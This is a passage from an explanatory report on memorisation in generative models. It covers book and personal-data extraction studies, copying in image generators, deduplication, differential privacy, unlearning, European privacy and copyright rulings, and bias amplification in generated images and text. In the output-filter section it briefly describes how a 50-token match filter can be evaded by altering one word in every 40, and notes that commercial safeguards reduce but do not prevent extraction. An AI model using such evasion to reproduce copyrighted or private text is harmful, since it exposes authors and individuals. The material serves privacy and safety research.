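The table's figures can't be used to rank the models, because each comes from a single run and the researchers chose different settings for each model to get as much text as they could. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its 4 per cent reflects its safeguards as well as how much it had memorised. That 4 per cent is still about 3,200 words, whereas the longest exact passage researchers extracted from ChatGPT in 2023 was slightly over 4,000 characters, or perhaps 700 words.

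Harry Potter is also an extreme case. Ahmed and colleagues tested eleven in-copyright books, mostly chosen because a Llama model was known to have memorised them. Even so, most experiments recovered 10 per cent or less. The only other in-copyright book recovered almost whole was *1984*, again from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None of the four models got past the opening of *The Duchess War*, a romance novel from 2012. They also failed to reproduce a novel published in July 2025, too late to be in their training data, as expected if the long matches come from memorisation.

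Repetition in the training data probably explains much of the difference between books. Fans, students and pirates have copied and quoted Harry Potter all over the web, while a less famous novel may appear only a few times. So an author cannot infer much about their own book from these results. All four models also have newer versions, which the experiment did not test.

### Do models leak personal data?

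Two studies from January 2026 seem to disagree. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) concluded in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that most apparent leaks are guesses. They tested email addresses and phone numbers in 32 languages on three multilingual mGPT models with 560 million, 1.3 billion and 13 billion parameters. The models' training data is public, so the researchers could check whether it contained an address or number.

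In the main test, the researchers gave a model the 100 tokens that came before an email address or phone number in the training data. The largest model completed 1.08 per cent of the email addresses and 0.23 per cent of the phone numbers. The researchers then measured how much of each answer was already in the prompt by dividing the length of the longest string of characters the two shared by the length of the answer. For example, if the prompt contains a fax number that shares nine digits in a row with a ten-digit phone number, the overlap is 0.9.

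The average overlap was 0.90 for email addresses the model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Among prompts with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero in every language. Many of the correct phone numbers had followed a fax number or extension that differed by only one or two digits.

Luo and colleagues also gave the models a person's name and asked for the email address. Only about 0.06 per cent of these prompts worked, and roughly 80 per cent of the addresses returned were at Gmail. Most followed a common pattern such as first name, full stop, last name, so anyone who knew the name could have guessed them.

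Overlap alone does not prove that an answer was a guess, because a model might have memorised an address that is also easy to guess. The low-overlap test would exclude that case. A comparison with addresses and numbers from outside the training data gives stronger evidence. As overlap rose, the model gave these higher probabilities too, and the increase was almost the same as for those in the training data. This suggests that being in the training data made little difference.

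The models did produce some real details without any hint. When asked only for lists, the largest model produced 140 real email addresses and 2,074 real phone numbers, about 0.3 per cent of what it generated. Luo and colleagues call this negligible, and the output often included generic addresses such as those that begin with "info". That may be a fair judgement of how useful the model would be to an attacker, but the 2,074 phone numbers could still matter to their owners if many are private individuals.

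Researchers can also try membership inference, which means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given item was in its training data. A simple version checks whether the model predicts the item unusually well. Luo and colleagues tried eight methods on passages containing email addresses. Average AUROC scores were between 50 and 60 per cent, where guessing gives 50. Morris and colleagues had predicted that such tests would fail for an average passage in any model trained on more than about 100 tokens per parameter. The 8-billion-parameter Llama model was trained on nearly 1,900 tokens per parameter.

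### Names in hospital records

In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) studied fine-tuning, a later stage of training. They fine-tuned seven models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. Their largest real dataset was 26,306 discharge summaries from a German hospital. They used these summaries, which contained names, to train the models to write follow-up plans, a task that does not require names.

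The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens before a name and checked whether it completed the name. In a second, stronger attack, they also gave it the name's first letter. The next table shows how many names each model completed correctly in the second attack, with the number of different names in brackets.

| Model and number of parameters | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
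| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 16 (9) | 21 (12) |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 25 (15) | 91 (15) |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 15 (12) | 47 (19) |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 40 (22) | 57 (25) |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 38 (24) | 24 (15) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 83 (41) | 48 (29) |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 90 (44) | 70 (36) |

The hospital's records were private, so the original models were presumably guessing from the context and the first letter. Fine-tuning raised the count in the four smallest models and lowered it in the three largest. The biggest rise was from 25 to 91, but the number of different names did not increase. When the researchers repeated that fine-tuning with other random starting points, the count averaged about 46.

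A looser count accepts any name that appears anywhere in the records. Without the first-letter hint, fine-tuning raised the number of different names from 1,528 to 4,626 in the Qwen3 model and from 558 to 1,236 in the 3-billion-parameter Llama. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the number fell from 1,002 to 310. Some of the increases may be due to chance, because fine-tuning also teaches a model to put German names in these places, and many patients have common names. Comparing the output with a list of names from another hospital would show how many matches to expect by chance.

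Szep and colleagues also directly compared the probabilities each model gave to the names in the records, and the fine-tuned model's were clearly higher than the original's. Together, the results are good evidence that fine-tuning can make small models more likely to reproduce names from private records, but much weaker evidence about how many patients it exposes.

### How both studies can be right

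The two studies examined different stages of training. Luo and colleagues studied only pretraining, where a model may process a web page just once among billions of others. Szep and colleagues trained on the same records 10 to 25 times during fine-tuning, so the model had many chances to learn even a name that appeared in only one summary. The data also differed. An email address often contains its owner's name, so a model can guess it from the page, while a patient's name is harder to work out from a medical history.

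Szep and colleagues' attack does give the model a hint, because it supplies the real text before the name. A hospital could realistically face such an attack, since someone with a copy of its records with the names removed could use the model to try to restore them. A company that fine-tunes a model on customer files therefore cannot rely on Luo and colleagues' reassuring result. That result is also weak evidence about the largest commercial models, because it comes from models of at most 13 billion parameters and memorisation increases with size.

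In the hospital records, how often a name appeared explained less than 24 per cent of the variation in how often the model produced it, which appears to contradict the usual account of repetition. Names in page headers were among the most frequent, but the model memorised them only when the researchers made each training step about ten times larger. A likely reason is that repeating a name is different from repeating a passage. A surname that appears in 50 different sentences does not teach the model which sentence it belongs to. Szep and colleagues suggest that the surrounding text and the task matter more than frequency. A hospital that removes only the most frequent names from its records may leave in place the ones the model is most likely to reproduce.

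### Why image generators copy

In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that Stable Diffusion, a widely used open-weight image generator, could reproduce images from its training data. They linked the copying to duplicates in that data. Later work has tried to explain how a model that starts from random noise can reproduce a specific photograph.

Kim, Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Diffusion Models Memorize*, trace the process through a technique called guidance, which makes pictures follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the network estimates the finished picture twice, once with the prompt and once without it. If c is the estimate with the prompt and u the estimate without it, the software uses

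u + g(c − u)

where g is a number greater than 1. At the first step there is only static to go on, so u is close to m, the average of all the training pictures. But suppose that the prompt is a caption from the training data and the model has learned the matching picture x very well. Then c is already close to x, and the combined estimate is about m + g(x − m). If g is 7.5, the software exaggerates whatever distinguishes that picture from the average by a factor of 7.5.

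The result becomes part of the input for the next step. The estimate without the prompt now starts from an image that already leans towards x, so it moves towards x as well. If both estimates equal x at the last step, the formula gives x + g(x − x), which is x, and the software outputs a copy. This mathematical account assumes the network makes the best possible estimates, which real networks only approach. But it explains why very low training loss on one captioned picture is a warning sign, and why such a caption can produce the same picture whatever static the software starts from.

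A model's design can also affect how much it copies. Kim and No (2026), in *Memorization In Stable Diffusion Is Unexpectedly Driven by CLIP Embeddings*, studied 458 prompts that reliably made Stable Diffusion 1.4 copy a training picture. The model pads every short prompt to 77 tokens by repeating the end-of-text marker. The part of the system that reads the prompt stores a summary of the whole prompt in this marker, so the image generator receives the same summary dozens of times. When the researchers blanked out the parts of the input representing the prompt's actual words, the pictures stayed much the same. The copying largely stopped when they changed the padding and blanked out the original end marker.

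Version 2.1 no longer fills short prompts with that marker, and it produces exact copies much less often. This fits Kim and No's explanation, although the two versions also use different software to read prompts. Version 2.1 may still have memorised just as much, because a picture can remain in the weights even when the old captions no longer reproduce it. Kim and No say that researchers have not yet tested newer image generators for copying as systematically.

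### Copies of patient scans

Hospitals are interested in synthetic scans as a way to share data with other researchers without exposing real patients. Aydin, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *RELICT-NI*, tested how safe that would be. They trained a diffusion model on 774 head scans from 387 patients with bleeding in the brain and generated 50 new scans. Two senior raters compared each new scan with the most similar training scan and judged 45 of the 50 to be copies, a category that included very similar scans with minor differences.

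The researchers also built an automatic check for copies. It measures how different a synthetic scan is from the closest training scan, then divides this by the average difference from the 50 closest. A ratio near 1 means no single patient's scan stands out, while a very low ratio suggests a copy. Among the first 50 synthetic scans, all the copies had ratios of 0.11 or less, and all the others had 0.39 or more. With a cut-off of 0.25, the check flagged 905 of another 1,000 synthetic scans as likely copies.

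Uschmann, Spreckelsen and Festag (2026) apply a similar idea to photographs of eyes in *Ensuring data protection for eye images*. They treat a synthetic image as safe if several real images resemble it almost as closely as the best match does. Because all head scans look somewhat alike, a general resemblance doesn't prove memorisation, and both methods avoid treating it as proof, the mistake that the matched comparison corrects in text.

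Aydin and colleagues' other experiment had a very different result. It used 1,782 scans of arteries in the brain and an older kind of generator, in which one network makes pictures and another tries to tell them from real ones. Raters judged only 5 of 50 synthetic scans to be copies. That may be an undercount, because they saw only the nearest training scan by one measure, and the nearest scan was different by other measures. The two experiments differed in the generator, the amount of data and the part of the body, so comparing them cannot show which of these caused the different results. The head scans did have two known risk factors: there were few of them, and each patient was scanned twice within a day.

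## What can be done about memorised data?

Developers can greatly reduce memorisation before and during training, but they have no reliable way to remove one person's data from a finished model. Removing duplicates from the training text takes little computing power and is effective. Differentially private training provides a mathematical privacy guarantee but makes models noticeably worse. Output filters and unlearning, which developers apply after training, offer much weaker guarantees. This creates a problem under European law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased.

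### Removing duplicates and personal details

Models mostly memorise text that recurs, so removing repeats from the training data should reduce memorisation. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that when a passage occurred ten times in the training data, models generated it about 1,000 times as often as a passage that occurred once. They also compared two 1.5-billion-parameter models, one trained on a large web collection and the other on the same collection without its repeated passages. In a million samples from each, the second model reproduced about a twentieth as much training text. Removing duplicates does not harm a model's predictions and sometimes improves them, according to *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021).

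Exact copies are easy to find. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, describes a first pass that removed about 17 per cent of documents as exact duplicates and left 40 billion. To find near copies, software can split each text into overlapping runs of five tokens and compare the two sets of runs, A and B:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard similarity, J, of two texts is the number of five-token runs they share divided by the number of different runs across both texts. *Predicting Memorization Before Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2026) treats two passages as near duplicates if J is at least 0.8. A 100-token passage has 96 runs. Changing one token in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 91 of 101 runs and J is 0.90. Changing four well-spaced tokens alters 20, so J falls to 76/116, or 0.66, and the copy stays in the training data.

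Near copies of a passage can help a model memorise it. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, fine-tuned a model on books in which they had planted ten versions of an invented 100-token passage, then used membership inference to test whether they could detect that the passage was in the training data. The AUROC was 90 per cent when the ten versions were identical, 87 per cent when each variant had four tokens changed, and 59 per cent when there was only a single copy. In the Pile, a widely used training collection, almost 30 per cent of repeated passages also had a near copy that differed by at most four tokens.

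Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, tested two other precautions by planting biographies, book passages and other texts in training data up to 256 times. Models memorised a text less when the same number of copies were in a larger training set, and they could forget a text that appeared only early in training. A developer can therefore reduce memorisation by diluting sensitive material in more data and placing it early in training. But both precautions require knowing which material is sensitive, and a developer who knows that could usually leave it out.

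Developers also search the training data for personal details. Software can recognise phone numbers and email addresses by their format, and a model trained for the purpose can mark names. The developer then deletes these details or replaces them with placeholders. No such tool finds everything. One that catches 99 per cent of ten million phone numbers still misses 100,000. Stricter settings delete harmless facts too, such as the names of authors and ministers. Even a record with no name can identify someone, since a rare diagnosis, a village and a date of admission may be enough.

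### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change the trained model. Imagine training on two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one has an extra record. Training involves randomness, so each dataset could produce many different models. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

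Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε (epsilon) means a stricter limit, and δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails.

Suppose a record contains a phone number that an attacker could guess only 1 time in 10 million from a model trained without that record. If ε is 5 (so e^ε is about 148) and δ is 1 in 100,000, training on the record raises the attacker's chance to at most about 1 in 40,000, which is useful protection. But the same ε limits membership inference only weakly, because an attacker who starts with an even chance of guessing whether the record was in the data could end up 99.3 per cent sure.

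Differential privacy gives little protection to details that are easy to guess. Liu, Evans and Xiong (2026) point out in *Beyond Indistinguishability* that it limits how much a record adds to an attacker's chance of success, but not the chance itself. A model can still produce an email address that can be guessed from its owner's name.

The usual guarantee also applies to each record rather than each person. If the phone number is in several records, the general rule multiplies ε by the number of records, and δ also grows. In this example, four records are enough to push the limit above 1, so it no longer rules anything out.

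The standard way to train under this limit is DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. For each record i in a batch of B records, the software computes a gradient g_i, which determines how that record would adjust the weights. It then uses

(1/B) × [Σ g_i × min(1, C/‖g_i‖) + σCξ]

where ‖g_i‖ is the size of the gradient and ξ is random noise, drawn separately for each weight. The "min" term is clipping, which shrinks any gradient larger than C down to size C. An unusual surname would otherwise cause a much larger change than an ordinary word, as described earlier. The noise, whose strength depends on σ, then hides much of what remains of any single record's effect.

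The amount of noise DP-SGD adds to the summed gradients does not depend on the number of records, so the noise matters less in a large batch. DP-SGD therefore works best with very large batches and a lot of computing power. It also has to clip each record's gradient separately, which ordinary training does not do.

### A test with planted phone numbers

Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026), in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, measured how well this protection works in practice. They planted 800 email addresses and phone numbers in fine-tuning data, each between 1 and 50 times, and fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. They gave each model the text that came before a planted detail and checked whether the detail appeared in its answer. The table gives averages over three training runs. DP-SGD used an ε of 5. The last two columns show accuracy on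 an ordinary task, judging how one sentence relates to another. The task has three possible answers, so guessing would score about 33 per cent.

| Model | Extracted at 10 copies, no protection | Extracted at 50 copies, no protection | Extracted at 50 copies, clipping only | Extracted at 50 copies, DP-SGD | Task accuracy, no protection | Task accuracy, DP-SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 64.4% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 78.8% | 47.4% |
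| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 88.1% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 86.5% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 1.1% | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% | 74.6% | 58.0% |
| VaultGemma, 1 billion | 0% | 45.8% | 45.0% | 0% | 54.1% | 32.4% |

Clipping gradients without adding noise delayed the leaks in some models. At 10 copies, it cut extraction from 64.4 to 2.2 per cent in Llama and from 88.1 to 40.8 per cent in Gemma 2. That benefit had disappeared by 50 copies, so the noise is essential. With DP-SGD, which combines clipping and noise, the researchers extracted nothing at any number of copies, even when they sampled ten answers for each detail.

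That is better than the formal guarantee, which applied to each copy separately and so gives almost no assurance for a detail that appears 50 times. The result therefore depends on the attacks that Noor and colleagues tried, and a better attack might succeed. Only 80 different details appeared 50 times, so even with no successful extractions, the true extraction rate could be up to about 4 per cent. All the models were small, and the researchers trained only a small set of added weights in each one, a common way to save computing power.

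A company can't rely on a safe number of repetitions, because that number changes with the training settings. Gemma 3 and VaultGemma may look safe at 10 copies in the table, but in separate runs, with training settings chosen for each model's performance, all four unprotected models leaked between 69 and 96 per cent of the details at 10 copies.

Those runs also help answer whether DP-SGD stopped the leaks only because the models had learned so little. With the better settings and an ε of 5, Gemma 2 scored 79.2 per cent on the sentence task, against 87.2 per cent without protection, and still leaked nothing. How much DP-SGD lowers performance depends heavily on the model and the tuning, though Llama's score still fell by more than 30 percentage points.

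### VaultGemma and the cost in facts

Private fine-tuning does not protect the data from a model's pretraining. Google therefore trained VaultGemma, an open-weight model with 1 billion parameters, with differential privacy from the start. Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, report an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. They ran the standard extraction test on about a million training passages and detected no exact or approximate memorisation. Every ordinary Gemma model they compared it with had memorised some training data.

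VaultGemma is much weaker than an ordinary model of its size. It scored 51.8 per cent on a set of school science questions, compared with 71.3 per cent for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3. On TriviaQA, a test of factual recall, it scored 11.2 per cent against Gemma 3's 39.8. Sinha and colleagues compare its usefulness to that of ordinary models from about five years earlier. Training it took 2,048 specialised chips and batches of about 518,000 sequences. Google has also fine-tuned models with several billion parameters privately, according to *JAX-Privacy* (2026), but fine-tuning needs far less data and computing than pretraining.

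VaultGemma's guarantee treats repeated sequences as separate records. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, and a phone number on hundreds of web pages would have hundreds of separate guarantees. Private pretraining also does not protect data added later, as VaultGemma's result of 45.8 per cent in Noor and colleagues' experiment shows.

Differential privacy can make a model produce more false statements. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on Wikipedia articles and checked the claims in the articles it then wrote. On AI topics that were new to the model, 37.7 per cent of claims were correct after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8 per cent with an ε of 16, and 31.6 per cent with the stronger privacy of an ε of 8. The drop from 37.7 to 33.8 per cent could be due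 to chance, but human checkers also found more unsupported claims with differential privacy. The noise added in training spreads probability over more possible next words, including wrong ones.

DP-SGD treats a rare public fact the same way as a rare private one, so some loss of knowledge is unavoidable. For the same reason, the loss tends to be greater for small groups. A hospital that fine-tunes on a few thousand patients' records may reasonably accept this loss to reduce the risk of exposing them, but a developer of a general chatbot would give up years of progress by using DP-SGD.

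### Output filters

Most commercial developers leave memorised text in the weights and try to stop the model from reproducing it. They can train the model to refuse requests for long copyrighted passages or private details. They can also compare each answer with an index of the training data and block it if, say, 50 tokens in a row match. This filter reliably stops exact copies of that length, but changing one word in every 40 gets past it. It also blocks legitimate quotation, and an attacker can infer from a block that the text was in the training data. Ahmed and colleagues found, using whole novels, that the safeguards on commercial models reduce extraction but do not prevent it.

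Image generators have a similar remedy. The guidance formula described earlier combines an estimate made with the prompt, c, and one made without it, u. Zhao, Triantafillou and Triantafillou (2026), in *You Don't Need All That Attention*, replace that formula with

u + s(c⁺ − u) − r(c − u)

where c⁺ is an estimate that gives less weight to the parts of the prompt that trigger the copy. The s term pulls the picture towards this safer version, and the r term pushes it away from the original. Pushing too hard gives a picture that no longer matches the prompt. Joo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, found the same trade-off across several methods, although theirs kept closer to the prompt for a given similarity to the training picture.

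None of these methods protects an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can run it without them.

### Unlearning

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. The only sure method is to delete the data and retrain from scratch, which is very expensive for a large model and requires finding every copy of the data, including paraphrases.

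Cheaper methods fine-tune the existing model. A simple one minimises

L_keep − λ × L_forget

where L_keep is the loss on data the model should still handle well and L_forget is the loss on the data to be forgotten. The minus sign makes the model worse at predicting the unwanted text, and λ sets how hard the developer pushes. If λ is too small, the text remains available, and if it is too large, the model loses related knowledge and may produce nonsense.

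Zhao and colleagues list two general weaknesses of unlearning. Each deletion request needs its own round of fine-tuning, and information that researchers believed they had removed often resurfaces, probably because fine-tuning can break the link between a prompt and an answer while leaving much of the underlying information in place. A model could then pass a test that uses only the original question but still answer a reworded one. Unlearning may be worthwhile for a few known passages, but developers cannot currently use it to prove to a regulator or a patient that the patient's data has gone.

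### Does a model contain personal data?

The GDPR's rights apply to personal data, so they cover a model's weights only if the weights count as personal data. The Hamburg data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model does not store personal data. It reasoned that the weights record relationships between fragments of words rather than information about identifiable people. On this view, people's rights cover a chatbot's inputs and outputs, and unlawful training does not in itself make it unlawful to use the finished model.

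The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, rejected the view that a model trained on personal data is automatically anonymous. Its Opinion 28/2024, issued in December 2024, said that regulators must examine each case. For a model to be anonymous, the likelihood of extracting personal data from it and the likelihood of obtaining such data through ordinary queries must both be insignificant. Regulators should consider all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use.

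The Board's position fits the evidence better than Hamburg's. A compressed photograph is also a list of numbers, yet it can show a person. Extraction tests show that some passages can be recovered almost word for word, although Hamburg is right that many apparent leaks are guesses. The Board's test can accommodate both findings. It could exclude a passage that would take 10^21 attempts to extract, because nobody is reasonably likely to make that many, while covering a phone number that anyone can get by asking the model. A developer with good extraction tests and a meaningful ε would have a much stronger claim that its model is anonymous than a developer with neither.

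Later law has not settled whether a model's weights are personal data. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about comments with the names replaced by codes, that data can be personal for one holder and not for another, depending on whether the holder has realistic means of identifying people. On that reasoning, the same weights could be personal data for a developer that holds the training set but not for a small firm that runs the model. In May 2025 a Cologne court refused to stop Meta from training on public Facebook and Instagram posts, but that urgent ruling was about training and did not decide the status of the weights.

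In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR, separate from the AI Act amendments that came into force in July 2026. The proposed changes would write a version of the holder-by-holder approach into the definition of personal data. Under another proposed provision, a developer would have to remove sensitive data, such as health details, that remained in a dataset or model despite precautions. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to stop the data from appearing in outputs. This provision would accept filters as a legal substitute for erasure in those cases, and it assumes that a model can contain personal data. California's privacy law has stated explicitly since 2025 that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it.

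### Access, correction and erasure

Even if the weights do count as personal data, the GDPR's rights are hard to apply to them. A shop can tell someone within a month what data it holds about them because it can search its customer records by name, but a model has no such records. The developer can search any training data it has kept, but many people share a name. It can also prompt the model, but different prompts may produce different answers, some memorised and others invented.

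Memorised data is also hard to correct. In 2024 the campaign group noyb complained that ChatGPT kept giving a wrong date of birth for a public figure, and that OpenAI had said it could block the information but not correct it. Fine-tuning might fix the answer to one question but leave the same error in the answer to another. A product that looks facts up in a database before answering is easier to correct, because someone can edit the entry.

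When someone asks a developer to erase their data from a model, the developer will usually filter the model's outputs instead. A filter that blocks the person's name also affects everyone else with that name and may hide legitimate reporting about a politician. Filtering is still useful, because most people who object to a model containing information about them are worried about what other users can learn from it. But the data stays in the weights, so a filter does not protect people if the developer publishes the weights or they leak.

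Regulators can order a company to delete a whole model. Opinion 28/2024 lists this among the possible penalties for unlawful training, if deleting part of the data is not possible and deleting the model is proportionate. American regulators have done this with smaller models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app, delete the facial recognition models it had built with users' pictures.

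An order to delete a large language model would have to cover backups and probably any fine-tuned versions, since these can retain what the original memorised. The company would lose its whole investment in the model and its customers would lose the service, possibly because of a very small share of the training data. A regulator would therefore struggle to show that deletion was proportionate unless the unlawful data was central to the model. Deleting the company's copy would also achieve little if the weights were already public.

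### Are memorised works copies?

Two copyright rulings a week apart gave different answers to a similar question. On 11 November 2025, the Munich regional court largely upheld a claim over nine song lyrics, brought against OpenAI by GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians. ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple requests, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025).

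The court found that the lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains that the court considered the lyrics to be copied in the model's weights, even though GEMA could not point to the specific data in the model. The court also held that the EU's copyright exception for text and data mining did not apply, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports. In July 2026, the same court reached a similar view of memorised music in GEMA's case against the song generator Suno. It compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also store works imperfectly, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

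The English High Court ruled on *Getty Images v Stability AI* on 4 November 2025. Tobitt (2025) reported that Getty dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stable Diffusion was trained in the UK. The court still had to decide whether the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. *[GB] High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others* (Wilkins, 2025) notes that the judge accepted that an intangible object could be an infringing copy. But she held that a model which "does not store or reproduce any copyright works" is not an infringing copy.

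The two courts applied different laws to different evidence. GEMA could show that ChatGPT reproduced the lyrics, while the English ruling rested on a finding that the model stored no copies. Studies described earlier showed that Stable Diffusion does reproduce some training pictures, so another claimant with proof of copying might do better. If memorised text in the weights counts as a copy, as it did in Munich, a developer that only filters its outputs still infringes and needs to prevent or remove the memorisation. The English approach, as it stands, gives developers much less reason to change the weights.

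Both rulings went to appeal. Ahmed and colleagues described the OpenAI case as under appeal in January 2026. Getty received permission to appeal on 16 December 2025, according to Shepherd and Wedderburn's *Getty Images v Stability AI* (2025), and its case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reports. Neither appeal appears to have been decided by early December 2026. The EU's Court of Justice is also considering a Hungarian case about Google's Gemini. An adviser to the court has suggested that Google could be liable when Gemini's answers reproduce news articles, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, but the advice is not binding.

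## How do generative models reproduce and amplify social bias?

Generative models reproduce the social biases in their training data, and common settings can make their output more biased than the data. Early studies of image generators probably overstated this amplification, because they used short test prompts that differ from the detailed captions used in training. Later experiments without that mismatch still found some amplification. Newer models are not reliably fairer than older ones, and some are biased in the opposite direction. It is less clear whether biased output changes what people believe, because the best experiment used an image search engine rather than a generative model.

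### More skewed than what?

Someone who calls a generative model biased may mean that its output mirrors skewed data, is more skewed than the data, or changes what people think or do. Counting pictures can support either of the first two claims, but only an experiment on people can establish an effect on their beliefs.

The simplest measure of amplification is

amplification = output share − reference share

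Whether a model appears to amplify bias can depend on whether its output is compared with its training data, labour statistics or an equal split. In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of people at work with pictures from its public training data. Women made up 10 per cent of the engineers in the generated pictures. The table compares that figure with four references, including the 2023 US workforce share that Gupta and Brown (2026) used in *Newer Is Not Fairer*.

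| Reference | Women among engineers | Amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| All training pictures captioned "engineer" | 25% | −15 |
| Training pictures whose captions do not mention gender | 10% | 0 |
| US workforce | 16% | −6 |
| Equal split | 50% | −40 |

A negative number means women are less common in the output than in the reference. The training data is the right reference for measuring what the model adds. Comparing the output with labour statistics measures the combined distortion of the data and the model, which matters more to someone looking at the pictures. Choosing an equal split as the reference is a judgement about what the pictures ought to show.

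Researchers also disagree about whether direction matters. Seshadri and colleagues measure how far each share is from an even split:

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the reference. Women are 92 per cent of American hair stylists but only 31 per cent of those that SDXL, a later version of Stable Diffusion, generated for Gupta and Brown. The simple difference is −61 points, a huge distortion. By the second formula A is 19 − 42, or −23, which counts as a reduction in bias because the pictures are closer to an even split than the workforce is. Seshadri and colleagues leave out jobs where the majority switches in this way.

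Labour statistics can also be a poor match for the prompt. Gupta and Brown's figure for scientists is 48 per cent women, but that category includes psychologists, who are about 75 per cent women, and physicists, who are about 20 per cent. A model that draws every scientist as a physicist would look very biased when compared with the 48 per cent figure and much less biased when compared with the 20 per cent figure.

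### Captions that mention the exception

A model picks up the skews in its training data, and captions can increase them because people tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. Seshadri and colleagues found that captions mentioned gender for 68 per cent of the training pictures of female mechanics and 30 per cent of those of male mechanics.

Suppose that 20 of 100 pictures of mechanics show women. If we remove the pictures whose captions mention gender, about 6 pictures of women and 56 of men remain, so the women's share falls from 20 to about 10 per cent. The prompt "a photo of a mechanic" doesn't mention gender either, so it is much closer to the remaining captions. A model given this prompt may therefore show 10 per cent women while matching the relevant part of its data exactly.

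To measure this effect, Seshadri and colleagues generated 500 pictures for each of 62 jobs and four prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.4. They then made the training captions and the prompts progressively more alike.

| Comparison | Average amplification (A), in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the job | 12.57 |
| Only captions that do not mention gender | 8.66 |
| Only the captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
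| Both restrictions | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

About two-thirds of the original figure therefore disappeared once the captions resembled the prompts. For two of the four prompts, the remaining amplification could have been due to chance. The last row is a lower bound, partly because many captions state the person's gender and the model nearly always followed them. Among captions that did not state gender, amplification was 2.05 points.

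This is a strong objection to the claim that the model itself exaggerates its data, but the pictures are just as skewed. Most users write short prompts, so they get the output shown in the first row.

### Settings that favour the likeliest option

Language models can amplify a skew when they choose a word. Suppose a model gives "he" a probability of 60 per cent and "she" 40 per cent. In the softmax formula given earlier, a temperature of T raises the ratio between two probabilities to the power 1/T. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio of 1.5 becomes 1.5², or 2.25, and the split becomes about 69/31. If the software always takes the most likely word (greedy decoding), it chooses "he" every time. The model's weights are the same in all three cases, so the extra skew comes entirely from the decoding setting.

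Some software also discards unlikely words. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes a common method, top-p sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds a chosen limit. In the earlier example, "My sister works as a", "nurse" and "teacher" have a combined probability of about 96.5 per cent, so "pilot" could never appear with a limit of 90 per cent.

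In generated stories, temperature changes the share of female protagonists less than the two-word example suggests. In *Who Gets Unmasked?* (2026), the language model Qwen2.5-7B wrote female protagonists in 78.6 per cent of stories at a temperature of 1, 79.3 per cent at 0.7, and 81.7 per cent with greedy decoding. If a single choice between two words determined the protagonist's gender, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would raise the share from 78.6 to about 93 per cent. The measured share at 0.5, with a top-p limit of 90 per cent, was only 80.5 per cent.

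The likely reason is that these figures are averages over different prompts. If the model assigns nearly all the probability to one gender for the protagonist in most prompts, lowering the temperature changes little for them. Temperature then matters mainly for prompts where the probabilities are close to even.

Raising the temperature is not a reliable remedy either. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) tested which pronouns GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI open-weight model, chose at temperatures of 0.3 and 0.7. The higher setting weakened the link between pronouns and cultural stereotypes when nothing earlier in the prompt hinted at a gender, but it had no consistent effect when the prompt contained relevant context. In *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026), a model answering survey questions as members of different groups gave overly uniform answers even at high temperatures.

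### Guidance in image generators

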